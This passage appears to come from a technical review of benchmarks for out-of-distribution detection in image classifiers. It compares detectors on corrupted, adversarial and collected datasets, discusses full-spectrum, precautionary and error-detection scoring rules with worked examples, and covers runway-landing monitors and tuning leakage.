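Guille-Escuret and colleagues built BROAD, a benchmark of twelve OOD sets for ImageNet, grouped into five kinds of shift. One kind is new classes, which come from three collected sets, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Another is corruption, which includes blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness from ImageNet-C, all at level 5. The other three are adversarial images, pictures from generative models, and photographs that show two or more known classes.

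The evaluation covered 17 detection scores on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROCs for seven of them and for a combined detector. DICE keeps only the most important weights in the last layer, and CADET compares several altered copies of the same image.

| Detector | Transformer, new classes | Transformer, corruptions | ResNet-50, new classes | ResNet-50, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
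| Energy | 95.5% | 83.8% | 73.8% | 91.1% |
| GradNorm | 90.9% | 85.0% | 75.5% | 89.4% |
| ViM | 95.8% | 79.8% | 81.6% | 87.0% |
| DICE | 55.7% | 86.7% | 74.5% | 91.4% |
| CADET | 20.9% | 79.7% | 66.8% | 87.2% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 83.3% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 95.6% | 72.7% | 89.4% |
| Combined detector | 95.0% | 92.8% | 80.4% | 90.6% |

On the transformer, as on MNIST, energy is better on new classes and GradNorm is better on corruptions, although the transformer's gap on corruptions is only about one point. On ResNet-50 the order is reversed, with GradNorm slightly better on new classes and energy on corruptions. The pattern on MNIST is therefore not a stable property of the two detectors.

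Across all 17 scores, the rank correlation between performance on new classes and performance on corruptions is about 0.3 on the transformer and 0.55 on ResNet-50. A detector that does well on one tends to do somewhat better than average on the other, but there are large exceptions. On the transformer, CADET detects corruptions fairly well but ranks most images of new classes as more normal than ID images. The correlation is lower on the transformer partly because 12 of the 17 scores lie between 90% and 98% on new classes, so small differences determine their order.

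Which kind is harder to detect depends on the network. With ResNet-50, all 17 scores did better on corruptions than on new classes, but with the transformer, 14 of the 17 did better on new classes. This may be because blur and noise change the transformer's features less than they change ResNet-50's.

The combined detector is meant to do well on everything. It lists several scores for each image, eight in the versions shown here. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to the lists from correctly classified ID images, and the detector flags an image if its list is unlikely under this mixture. It can therefore catch an image whose scores are each ordinary but rarely occur together.

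On the transformer, the combined detector averaged 84.4% over the five kinds of shift, compared with 77.6% for the best single score. On ResNet-50, Guille-Escuret and colleagues claim a gain of 4.04 points, but their table shows a gain of 1.94 points, from 71.93% for a single score called SHE to 73.87% for the combined detector. The combined detector can take up to about 14 times as long as a normal pass through the network. A faster version with five scores adds 19% to 25% to the time of a normal pass and reaches 82.7% on the transformer.

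BROAD also includes a rare check on collected images with valid labels. Guille-Escuret and colleagues wanted to make sure that their set of photographs with several known objects tested the number of objects, so they built a companion set from the same source, COCO, with only one of the chosen classes in each picture. Every detector performed close to chance on the companion set. When the network had a correct label for a photograph, detectors could not reliably flag it just because it came from another dataset, at least for two collections that look as similar as COCO and ImageNet.

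### Corruptions agree with photographs, attacks don't

The most recent of these comparisons is more favourable to testing with corruptions. Kozyra and Reinert ran ten detectors on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their collected sets were house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes, and they also used CIFAR-10-C and three adversarial attacks. The table shows the average AUROC for seven of the ten:

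| Detector | Collected sets | CIFAR-10-C | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 85.2% | 62.6% | 35.5% |
| ASH | 85.0% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.9% | 61.5% | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.3% | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| TASTE | 76.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| ReAct | 70.8% | 54.0% | 59.8% |

Energy and ASH lead on both the collected sets and CIFAR-10-C, and ReAct comes last on both. Across all ten detectors, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.76. However, Energy's AUROC drops from 85% on collected images to 63% on corrupted ones, and the ten detectors are within nine points of each other on CIFAR-10-C. A tester could use the collected sets to make a reasonable guess at which detector is best on corruptions, but would badly overestimate how well it works.

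It isn't clear why the agreement is stronger than in BROAD. The two studies used different networks, detectors and ID data, and BROAD used only four corruptions at the highest severity. Neither correlation is very precise, because the studies compared 10 and 17 detectors, some of which are closely related.

Detectors' rankings on adversarial images, however, have a correlation of about −0.3 with their rankings on the collected sets, and energy does worse than chance on adversarial images. Kozyra and Reinert found an even larger gap on ImageNet, where energy had an AUROC of 90% on collected images and 22% on adversarial ones. SCOPED, a detector that uses a diffusion model, had an AUROC of 48% on the collected images and 79% on the adversarial ones.

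A likely explanation is that a successful attack pushes an image far into the wrong class, where the logits are large and the network's confidence is high. Energy then scores the image as especially normal. In the MNIST table, though, energy reached 94% on adversarial digits. Azeem and colleagues used only FGSM, which takes a single step and may leave the image near a decision boundary. Kozyra and Reinert also included PGD and AutoAttack, which refine the attack over many steps. Reporting one average for FGSM, noise and blur as "generated inputs" would therefore hide the most important difference.

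### Test images from a GAN

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a tester may not need a separate OOD dataset at all. They trained GANs to produce images that look similar to the ID data but show none of its classes. The training favours images on which several classifiers disagree, as measured by

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

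where H is entropy. If one of two classifiers is certain that an image shows a cat and the other is certain that it shows a dog, the average prediction is 50% for each. Its entropy is log 2, or 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so I is 0.69. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues kept images with values between 0.4 and 0.8. Many contain patches of a familiar object in a jumbled order.

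They then tested confidence, entropy, the largest logit, energy and an ensemble of five networks on six ImageNet classifiers, and tested Mahalanobis distance on two of them. Within each classifier, the detectors ranked in the same order on the GAN images as on ImageNet-O, Species, OpenImage-O and Textures. The GAN images were harder than all of these sets except Species.

The GAN images show no known class, so they test semantic shift, as the conventional sets are meant to. The result therefore isn't evidence about simple distortions, such as noise added to a photograph of a dog, which leave the class unchanged. The detectors are also closely related, because all but Mahalanobis distance use the network's logits or softmax probabilities. The comparison omits GradNorm, which swapped ranks with energy in other experiments.

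Mukhoti and colleagues used a second GAN to make a set that is closer to a distortion, altering ID photographs strongly while keeping their labels recognisable to a group of classifiers. They measured calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, which for one transformer rose from 3.6% on ordinary ImageNet images to 26.2% on the altered ones. They didn't measure how well detectors separate the altered images from clean ones. A network so overconfident on distorted images might well mislead a confidence-based detector, but this has to be tested separately.

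### Robust classifiers

Studies of classifier accuracy test the same question indirectly and on a larger scale. They examine whether training that makes a classifier more accurate on artificial noise and blur also helps with naturally different photographs. Both groups of images keep valid labels, so the comparison avoids the usual mixture of semantic and covariate shift.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, some artificial and some natural. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions and several adversarial attacks. The natural ones included ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected by repeating the original ImageNet process, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes.

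A better classifier usually does better on every test, so they separated robustness from general accuracy. Suppose classifier A falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and classifier B from 90% to 76%. B is still more accurate, but it loses 14 points where A loses 5. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on ordinary and shifted images, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from standard classifiers with the same acc₁. If standard classifiers at 90% usually reach 78% on the shifted images, B has an effective robustness of −2 points.

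They found that robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Most training methods meant to improve robustness did not help on the natural sets. Training on more varied data helped in several cases, but the gains were small. Among accurate classifiers, the largest gains they list on the natural sets are between 1 and 2 points.

Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks were a partial exception. They were tested on sets of nearly identical video frames, using the frame in each set that the classifier handled worst. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the first dataset's worst frames than the same networks without that training, because their accuracy was lower to begin with, even though it dropped less on the worst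 frames.

The result weakens the assumption that artificial noise can substitute for natural changes in appearance, but it doesn't directly apply to detectors. A classifier can fail on an unusual photograph that a detector correctly flags, and classification accuracies don't measure how often this happens.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) argues that the choice of corruptions matters. It accepts that the usual synthetic benchmarks can predict natural robustness poorly, and proposes a method for selecting corruptions that predict it better. This is compatible with the findings of Taori and colleagues, who limited their conclusion to the synthetic tests and natural datasets available at the time.

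## Should a detector reject a distorted image that the classifier still gets right?

When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, their network still classified about 8,040 of the 10,000 correctly. Suppose a detector flags one of these, a recognisable cat that the network classified as a cat. Researchers who use brightened photographs as OOD inputs count the alarm as a success. Those who want a detector to find unknown objects count it as a false alarm, because a cat is a known object. Others count it as a false alarm only because the network was right, and would want the alarm if the network had misclassified the cat as a frog.

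### Rejecting as a precaution

A network's test accuracy is evidence about images like the test images. If nobody has measured how often the network is right on very bright photographs, a correct answer on one of them may be luck. A running system has no labels, so nobody can tell at the time whether an answer is correct, but an engineer can check whether the input matches the test conditions.

A distortion can also be the first sign of a fault. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added three levels of Gaussian noise to synthetic images of aircraft approaching a runway. Their network, which locates the runway, failed on 20% of the clean images and on 32%, 60% and 82% of the noisy ones. It was still right on about two-thirds of the images at the lowest noise level, but if the noise comes from a failing camera,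 those correct answers don't make the camera safe to keep using. An alarm at this stage leaves time to switch to another instrument before the network fails on most frames.

Dario and colleagues find a high rejection rate acceptable for such corruptions because these are relatively rare in practice. This argument is more convincing for broken cameras than for rain or dusk, which a car may encounter every week.

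### Accepting every image with a known label

The opposite rule is called full-spectrum detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, adopted it from earlier work. The benchmark counts covariate-shifted images as ID, along with the clean test images. It takes the shifted images from established sets such as ImageNet-C, which contains artificial corruptions, and ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys. Only images of unknown classes count as OOD, so a detector should accept a foggy image of a dog but flag a clear photograph of an animal the network has no class for.

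Those who think a detector should accept such an image give two reasons. The first is that a person sorting pictures into dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown, and a detector should agree with people on this. The second is that a system usually withholds its answer on a flagged image or marks the answer as unreliable, so a detector that flags every foggy picture wastes the work developers put into making classifiers cope with fog and blur.

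A perfect full-spectrum detector accepts an image if its correct label is among the known classes, whether or not the classifier predicts that label. If "dog" is a known class and the classifier labels a foggy photo of a dog as a car, the detector still accepts the image.

### Counting only the network's errors

Guérin and colleagues would judge a detector by the network's answers. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right,

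D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. The perfect monitor accepts everything in this set and rejects everything else. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, and "error detection" is a simpler name for it. The same photograph can be in scope for one network and out of scope for another, so a monitor's results hold only for the network it was tested with.

On one view, OOD detection was always a stand-in for detecting the classifier's errors. Researchers assumed that a network classifies inputs correctly if they resemble its training data and incorrectly otherwise, so detecting unusual data would amount to detecting errors. A tester who has labelled images and the network's predictions can count the errors directly and doesn't need a stand-in.

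The three rules score an alarm as follows:

| The detector flags | Precaution | Full-spectrum | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright cat, classified correctly | correct alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| A bright cat, classified as a frog | correct alarm | false alarm | correct alarm |
| A normal cat, classified as a frog | false alarm | false alarm | correct alarm |
| A dinosaur, which CIFAR-10 has no class for | correct alarm | correct alarm | correct alarm |

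All three rules treat the dinosaur the same way. The precautionary and full-spectrum rules score every alarm on a brightened cat photograph differently, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 brightened photographs and accepts 10,000 normal ones. Under the precautionary rule, it has a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms. The full-spectrum rule counts all 20,000 images as ID, so the 10,000 alarms are all false and the false alarm rate is 50%.

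### What a perfect OOD detector misses

The same detector can be scored on how well it finds the network's errors, using the accuracies from the brightness series. The network is 93.7% accurate on the 10,000 normal photographs, so it misclassifies 630, and the detector accepts all of them. At a brightness factor of 2, accuracy is 80.4%, so the network misclassifies 1,960 of the 10,000 brightened photographs. The detector flags all of these, which is 76% of the 2,590 total errors. But it also flags the 8,040 brightened photographs that the network classifies correctly, so only 20% of its alarms are for errors.

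| 10,000 normal photographs plus 10,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of errors caught | Share of alarms that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightened by a factor of 2 | 1,960 | 630 | 76% | 20% |
| brightened by a factor of 3 | 4,480 | 630 | 88% | 45% |
| brightened by a factor of 4 | 6,210 | 630 | 91% | 62% |
| of new classes | 10,000 | 630 | 94% | 100% |

The detector misses the same 630 errors in every row. It appears to improve only because adding OOD images increases the total number of errors. At factor 2, it also discards 8,040 correct answers.

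Mixing the two groups in equal numbers makes OOD detection look more useful than it would be in most applications. If only 100 photographs at factor 3 arrive with the 10,000 normal ones, they add about 45 errors to the 630, and the perfect OOD detector catches 7% of all errors. With 100 images of new classes instead, it catches 14%.

An OOD detector also misses more errors when the network is less accurate. The CIFAR-100 classifiers in OpenOOD v1.5 are about 77% accurate, so they misclassify 2,275 of 10,000 clean images. With 10,000 images of new classes added, a perfect OOD detector would catch 81% of all the errors.

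### Fifty-four tests of six monitors

Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect OOD detectors on a larger scale, in 54 scenarios. They used all 27 of their OOD sets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, each with both a DenseNet and a ResNet.

The median share of errors caught was below 93% on new classes. It was lower still on brightened, blurred or pixelated images and on adversarial ones, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions. It rejected no correct predictions on new classes, because a network can't correctly label a class it wasn't trained to recognize. This assumes that the out-of-distribution test sets contain no objects from known classes.

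They then ran six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, maximum softmax probability, energy, and the last two again with ReAct, which clips unusually high activations. They used a statistical test to compare each pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, first on how well they found OOD images and then on how well they found errors. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at catching OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer for errors. A developer who chose a monitor from the OOD results could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

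The 54 scenarios share three ID datasets and a handful of networks, so they aren't independent, and the test may overstate how certain the differences are. For every monitor except the box monitor, the researchers used the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of targets a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Finding that threshold requires labelled test data, which a developer may not have.

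Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. The ResNet misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but such images tend to be outliers, and a box has to be much larger to include them. Because the goal was to catch errors, Guérin and colleagues tried leaving these images out. The box monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, averaged over the 54 scenarios, and about 68% of its alarms were still for actual errors.

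### Full-spectrum results from 2023

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Most lost more than ten points of AUROC on near-OOD sets when shifted images were also counted as in-distribution. These are the results for four of them. The first three work on an ordinary trained network, while MOS requires training with the classes sorted into groups.

| Detector | Standard | Full-spectrum | Loss |
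|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 15.2 |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 12.6 |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 10.3 |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 6.7 |

The order of the four methods reverses completely. They are a small sample of the nearly 40 methods, and GradNorm and MOS were almost tied initially, but the softmax baseline clearly drops from first to last.

These AUROCs may also hide how badly the detectors do on the shifted images themselves. A full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average,

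AUROC_full = w · AUROC_clean + (1 − w) · AUROC_shifted,

where w is the share of clean images on the ID side. If w is one half, maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 2 × 60.8 − 76.0 = 45.6% on the shifted images. It would then rank a typical shifted dog as more suspicious than a clear photograph of an unknown object. MOS would be at about 59%.

Training on altered images helped in the near-OOD tests. With AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training picture, SHE rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum result on these sets. Maximum softmax probability gained only 2.4 points. AugMix brought no such benefit on far-OOD sets, where SHE stayed at 83% and GradNorm fell from 83% to 81%.

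The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on clean ImageNet images but 54.4% once the shifted images were included. A detector that followed the full-spectrum rule perfectly would accept all of these images, even though the classifier would get nearly half of them wrong. This makes the rule a poor safety check, though it is fine for finding unknown objects.

### Unusual photographs as ID data

A 2026 method called CoOD is meant to accept unusual pictures of known objects while still noticing small differences between objects. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start by asking a language model to list the visible parts of each class. CoOD uses CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, to find these parts in an image. It then computes two scores. One measures how well each part matches its description, so a bucket might fail as a "basket"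 because its body has the wrong texture. The other compares the arrangement of the parts with stored ID images, so a cup with its handle on the inside would fail even though every part looks normal. The final score is a weighted sum,

CoOD(x) = CSS(x) + α · CCS(x),

where CSS is the score for the parts and CCS the score for their arrangement.

In the hardest full-spectrum test of CoOD, the ID images were all shifted images, such as sketches and renditions, from 314 ImageNet classes, and the OOD images were ordinary ImageNet photographs from the other 686 classes. A detector that reacts to style will reject the ID images and accept the OOD ones. CoOD reached an AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 69.0% for the best existing detector and 59.4% for energy. With its threshold set to accept 95% of the ID images, CoOD still accepted 58% of the OOD images.

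CoOD doesn't always lead. When Liu and colleagues used ObjectNet as ID data, with 104 familiar kinds of object in odd positions and cluttered scenes, CoOD had an AUROC of 93.6% on an unmodified CLIP, and the much older ODIN had 95.1%. ObjectNet was harder than ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes for nine of the 17 detectors and variants, easier for seven and equally hard for one. CoOD is also slow, at 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for a standard CLIP detector.

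All these shifted images are collected rather than generated. Testing on them can show that a detector accepts a sketch or an upturned chair, but it provides little evidence about whether the detector would accept a noisy photograph.

### The same fog on both sides

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same corruption to ID and OOD images, because fog on a road affects a car's view of known and unknown objects alike. It used the 15 standard corruption types, all at level 5, in batches that were half ID and half OOD.

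This design avoids the dispute over what an alarm on a distorted image is worth. Imagine one detector that responds only to corruption and another that responds only to unknown objects, each without error. For the full-spectrum column, assume that half of the ID images are corrupted and all the OOD images are clean. The AUROCs would be:

| Imaginary detector | Corrupted images count as OOD | Full-spectrum | Same corruption on both sides |
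|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to corruption | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Responds only to unknown objects | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The 25% is the average over two kinds of pair. The corruption detector scores 50% when a clean OOD image is paired with a clean ID image, because it can't distinguish them. It scores 0% when a clean OOD image is paired with a corrupted ID image, because it always ranks the corrupted image as more likely to be OOD. When every image has the same corruption, detecting it doesn't affect the score.

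The method that Lee and colleagues propose, DART, adjusts itself while it runs. It sorts the first batch into probably known and probably unknown images by maximum softmax probability, then averages the network's features in each group to get two reference points. It scores each later image by its distances to them,

score = 1 − d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD).

An image at distance 2 from the ID point and 6 from the OOD point scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, so it is probably known. After each batch, DART regroups the images by this score, drops outliers and moves both points towards the new averages, so the points adjust as the weather in the images changes. It also periodically checks whether the two points have swapped places. The final score is an average over several layers, because different corruptions damage different layers.

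The table shows average AUROCs over five OOD sets:

| Detector | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% | 77.7% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 64.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 72.8% | 61.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.9% | 37.8% | 65.4% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.6% | 26.3% | 59.2% |

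The bottom three detectors compare an image with stored statistics from the clean training data, and on corrupted ImageNet they score far below chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the stored statistics no longer match the incoming images. That explains why the detectors lose accuracy, but not why they fall below 50%. On CIFAR-100 the same three do about as well as the softmax baseline, so scoring below chance isn't a general property of these methods.

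OODD, another self-adjusting method, beat DART on corrupted CIFAR-100, scoring 83.6%. DART was slightly ahead under corruption on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult unknown objects, with 66.6% to OODD's 65.8%.

Some of DART's best results look too good. It scored 93% on corrupted scenes from Places, although a detector that responds only to unknown objects should reach only about 70% there, because the set also contains known ones. Unless this test used images with far fewer known objects, DART must have been telling the two datasets apart by something else. That is likely, because it looks for whatever splits the stream into two groups, and a stream made from two datasets can always be split by source. When all five OOD sets were mixed, the AUROC dropped to 68%. Lee and colleagues consider such mixtures unrealistic, which is fair for a car, but a car on a real road wouldn't encounter unknown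 objects from a single separate dataset either.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues don't choose between the rules. They give the runway detector three monitors, each with its own job:

- **Operating conditions.** Before the network sees an image, this monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits, for example that it is within 3 nautical miles of the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. It uses other sensors and ignores the image.
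- **OOD data.** This monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
- **Model errors.** After the network has answered, a box monitor checks whether the values behind each detected runway resemble those of correct detections in training.

Under this scheme, a monitor counts as an OOD monitor only if it uses the input alone. If a detector uses the network's features or outputs, testers can't tell whether an alarm means that the image is out of distribution or that the network has misclassified a normal one. Maximum softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance therefore count as error monitors, and testers should score them on how well they detect the network's errors.

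The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network hadn't seen in training, and on corrupted copies of them. An answer counted as correct only if the predicted box closely matched the real runway. They report each result as a share of all images. Dividing by the number of wrong and right answers makes the two image-based monitors easier to compare:

| Test images | Network errors | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: good images rejected | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: good images rejected |
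|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Brightness, medium | 45% | 99% | 98% | 28% | 16% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 32% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

In most rows, the OOD monitor rejects images the network classifies correctly at nearly the same rate as those it gets wrong. When the monitor detects a condition, it rejects almost every image in it, as precaution requires. But within any one condition, it is no better at finding errors than random rejection. It also misses most of the medium-blur images, even though the network fails on 39% of them.

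The error monitor works as intended on clean images, where it is more than twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. On noisy images, it is more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one. One possible reason is that it examines only the runways the network has detected, so it raises no alarm when noise makes the network miss the runway altogether.

With all three monitors on, the system caught 48% of the errors on the clean test set and rejected 39% of the good images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

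The specification for this system allows landings only in clear daylight, so rejecting a foggy image is correct even when the network finds the runway. The monitor for operating conditions can't check for fog because the dataset has no weather records, so the OOD monitor has to detect it from the pixels. By contrast, the system is supposed to work with a noisy camera on a clear day, and the OOD monitor is there because the training data may not have covered those conditions.

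### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Rejecting all distorted images as a precaution suits systems approved only for certain operating conditions, and cameras whose faults someone can repair. The full-spectrum rule, which accepts distorted images of known classes, suits searches for new classes. A biologist looking for possible new species in wildlife camera images, for example, doesn't want the detector to flag every misty picture of a deer. Error detection, which aims to reject only the images the classifier gets wrong, suits systems that act on each answer, such as a program that sorts parcels by reading the address.

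For such a system, the dispute over distorted images comes down partly to costs. Let a be the network's accuracy under some distortion. Rejecting every image with that distortion prevents a share 1 − a of errors and loses a share a of correct answers, so it pays off if

cost of an error / cost of a lost answer > a / (1 − a).

For the brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, the ratio on the right is 4.1 at factor 2, 1.2 at factor 3 and 0.6 at factor 4. If an error is twice as bad as a lost answer, the system should accept photographs at factor 2 and reject those at factors 3 and 4, unless a monitor can pick out the errors among them. For undistorted photographs the ratio is about 15. If an error is more than 15 times as bad as a lost answer, the network on its own isn't accurate enough even for these.

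## How should a benchmark use the two kinds?

Generated inputs take little work to make and are easy to control. A program can distort any ID dataset automatically, and each distorted image can be compared with its original. If a detector flags a noisy "7" but accepts the clean one, the noise caused the alarm, because nothing else differs. The tester can also increase the distortion in steps. But adding noise to a digit can't turn it into a letter or a frog, so new content has to come from other datasets. A person has to choose those images, check them for known objects and convert them to the network's input format.

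A benchmark therefore needs both kinds. It is harder to decide which inputs developers may use for tuning and how to combine the results.

### Three software packages

In Monitizer, a user who adds a dataset gets the generated classes automatically but has to write code for each collected class.

OpenOOD v1.5, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, can tune detectors that work on an already trained network. It searches possible settings and keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation images. This conflicts with Azeem and colleagues' 2024 comparison of their tool, Monitizer, with others, which says that OpenOOD supports neither tuning nor generation. OpenOOD v1.5 takes its distorted images from ready-made sets such as ImageNet-C and counts them as ID. Monitizer counts noisy images as OOD, so a detector that ignores noise does badly in Monitizer and well in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test.

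PyTorch-OOD is more like a collection of components, including ready-made corrupted sets such as MNIST-C, many collected sets, and images of pure noise with an adjustable mean and spread. Its list of datasets has no tool for distorting a user's own images, so someone with a set of X-rays would need other software to distort them. It can also split a labelled dataset into known and unknown classes, with different unknown classes for tuning and for testing.

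A dataset can be included in a library and still be a poor test. PyTorch-OOD still includes the downsized LSUN and TinyImageNet images from the early ODIN experiments. Zhang and colleagues left these out of OpenOOD because resizing had added obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

### Over a hundred papers, no common test

Zhang and colleagues charted the ID and OOD datasets in more than 100 papers from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They found no consistent pattern, so two papers that each report an AUROC of 95% may have used entirely different test inputs. Several papers used problematic data such as the shrunken images.

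A fixed list of test sets makes results comparable, but the detector a paper recommends can still depend on its choice of ID dataset. In OpenOOD's tests on near-OOD sets, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 90.6% with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and ASH had 75.3%. With ImageNet as ID data, the figures were 71.1% for nearest neighbours and 78.2% for ASH.

The survey also criticises methods whose developers trained or tuned them on the OOD data used for testing. ODIN is one of the examples.

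### Tuning for one target

Most detectors have settings that someone must choose, such as a threshold or the temperature T in the energy score. Monitizer can choose them automatically. Let θ stand for the settings, D(θ) for the share of a target OOD class that the detector flags, and A(θ) for the share of ID inputs it accepts. In the experiments by Azeem and colleagues, the tool looked for

the θ with the highest D(θ), subject to A(θ) ≥ 70%.

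The search can try random settings, work through a grid, or follow the gradient. The default configuration file sets the target to Gaussian noise and the search to a single random draw, so a user who leaves the file unchanged tries only one setting.

The 70% limit lets a detector flag up to 30% of clean digits. If a detector has one threshold, flagging more inputs can never lower its detection rate, so the best setting should use almost all of the 30%. The Gaussian monitor did so when the target was CIFAR-10 photographs, accepting 71% of clean digits. Energy accepted 97% and caught only 17% of the photographs, so its random search had probably stopped far from the best threshold. Azeem and colleagues attribute the Gaussian monitor's better detection to this trade-off between accepting clean digits and catching photographs.

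They then changed the target to the Japanese characters of KMNIST, and the order of the two monitors on noisy digits reversed:

| Target | Search method for energy | Monitor that flags more clean digits | Monitor that flags more noisy digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | random | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Japanese characters | grid | Energy | Energy |

In both runs, the monitor that caught more noise also raised more false alarms. The reversal may have little to do with photographs and characters, especially since the search method for energy changed at the same time. To avoid this problem, a tester can tune each detector and then reset its threshold so that all accept the same share of ID validation images, such as 95%. For the box monitor, that means enlarging the boxes.

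The target can still matter at equal false alarm rates, because it also affects settings such as the temperature. In a third run, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and blurred photographs as the target, energy did better than the Gaussian monitor on six OOD classes and worse on four. Azeem and colleagues also tuned energy for photographs and Japanese characters together, with several weightings of the two. Every weighting led to the same balance except the one that gave the characters no weight. With that weighting, the monitor accepted more clean digits and caught fewer characters.

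### Leakage

Suppose a developer tunes a detector on 5,000 digits with Gaussian noise and tests it on 5,000 other digits with Gaussian noise. The detector can't have memorised the test images, because no image appears in both groups, but it may have adapted to Gaussian noise in particular. The result is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to images taken through a scratched lens. Anyone who tunes with Monitizer's default target and then uses the result for Gaussian noise has this problem.

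Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the effect with collected sets. They fitted each detector in two ways and tested it on the same images both times. In one version, the detector was fitted on other images from the test dataset. In the other, it was fitted only on different OOD datasets. These are some of the average AUROCs, over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures:

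| What the developer fits on OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| A weighted sum of 13 scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| A small neural network on the 13 scores | 93.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| A linear detector on the classifier's features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

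On CIFAR-100, the linear detector in the last row seems to beat the unfitted one by 14 points, but it does six points worse than the unfitted one on a new dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the linear detector appears to miss 26% of OOD images but misses 80% of those from a new dataset.

A linear detector looks along one direction in feature space, and different OOD datasets lie in different directions from the ID data. Let Δ be the shift from the average ID features to those of the test dataset, and let α be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. Lee and Kang show that fitting on the test dataset improves the separation between ID and OOD scores by

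‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos α),

measured in standard deviations of the score. With a shift of length 2 and an angle of 60°, the detector separates the groups by 2 standard deviations if the developer fitted it on the test dataset and by 1 otherwise. That corresponds to AUROCs of about 92% and 76%. Across the ImageNet networks, the predicted gaps had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones.

The same geometry should apply to distortions, though Lee and Kang didn't test them. If noise and blur shift the features in different directions, a detector fitted on noise will look better on noise than on blur.

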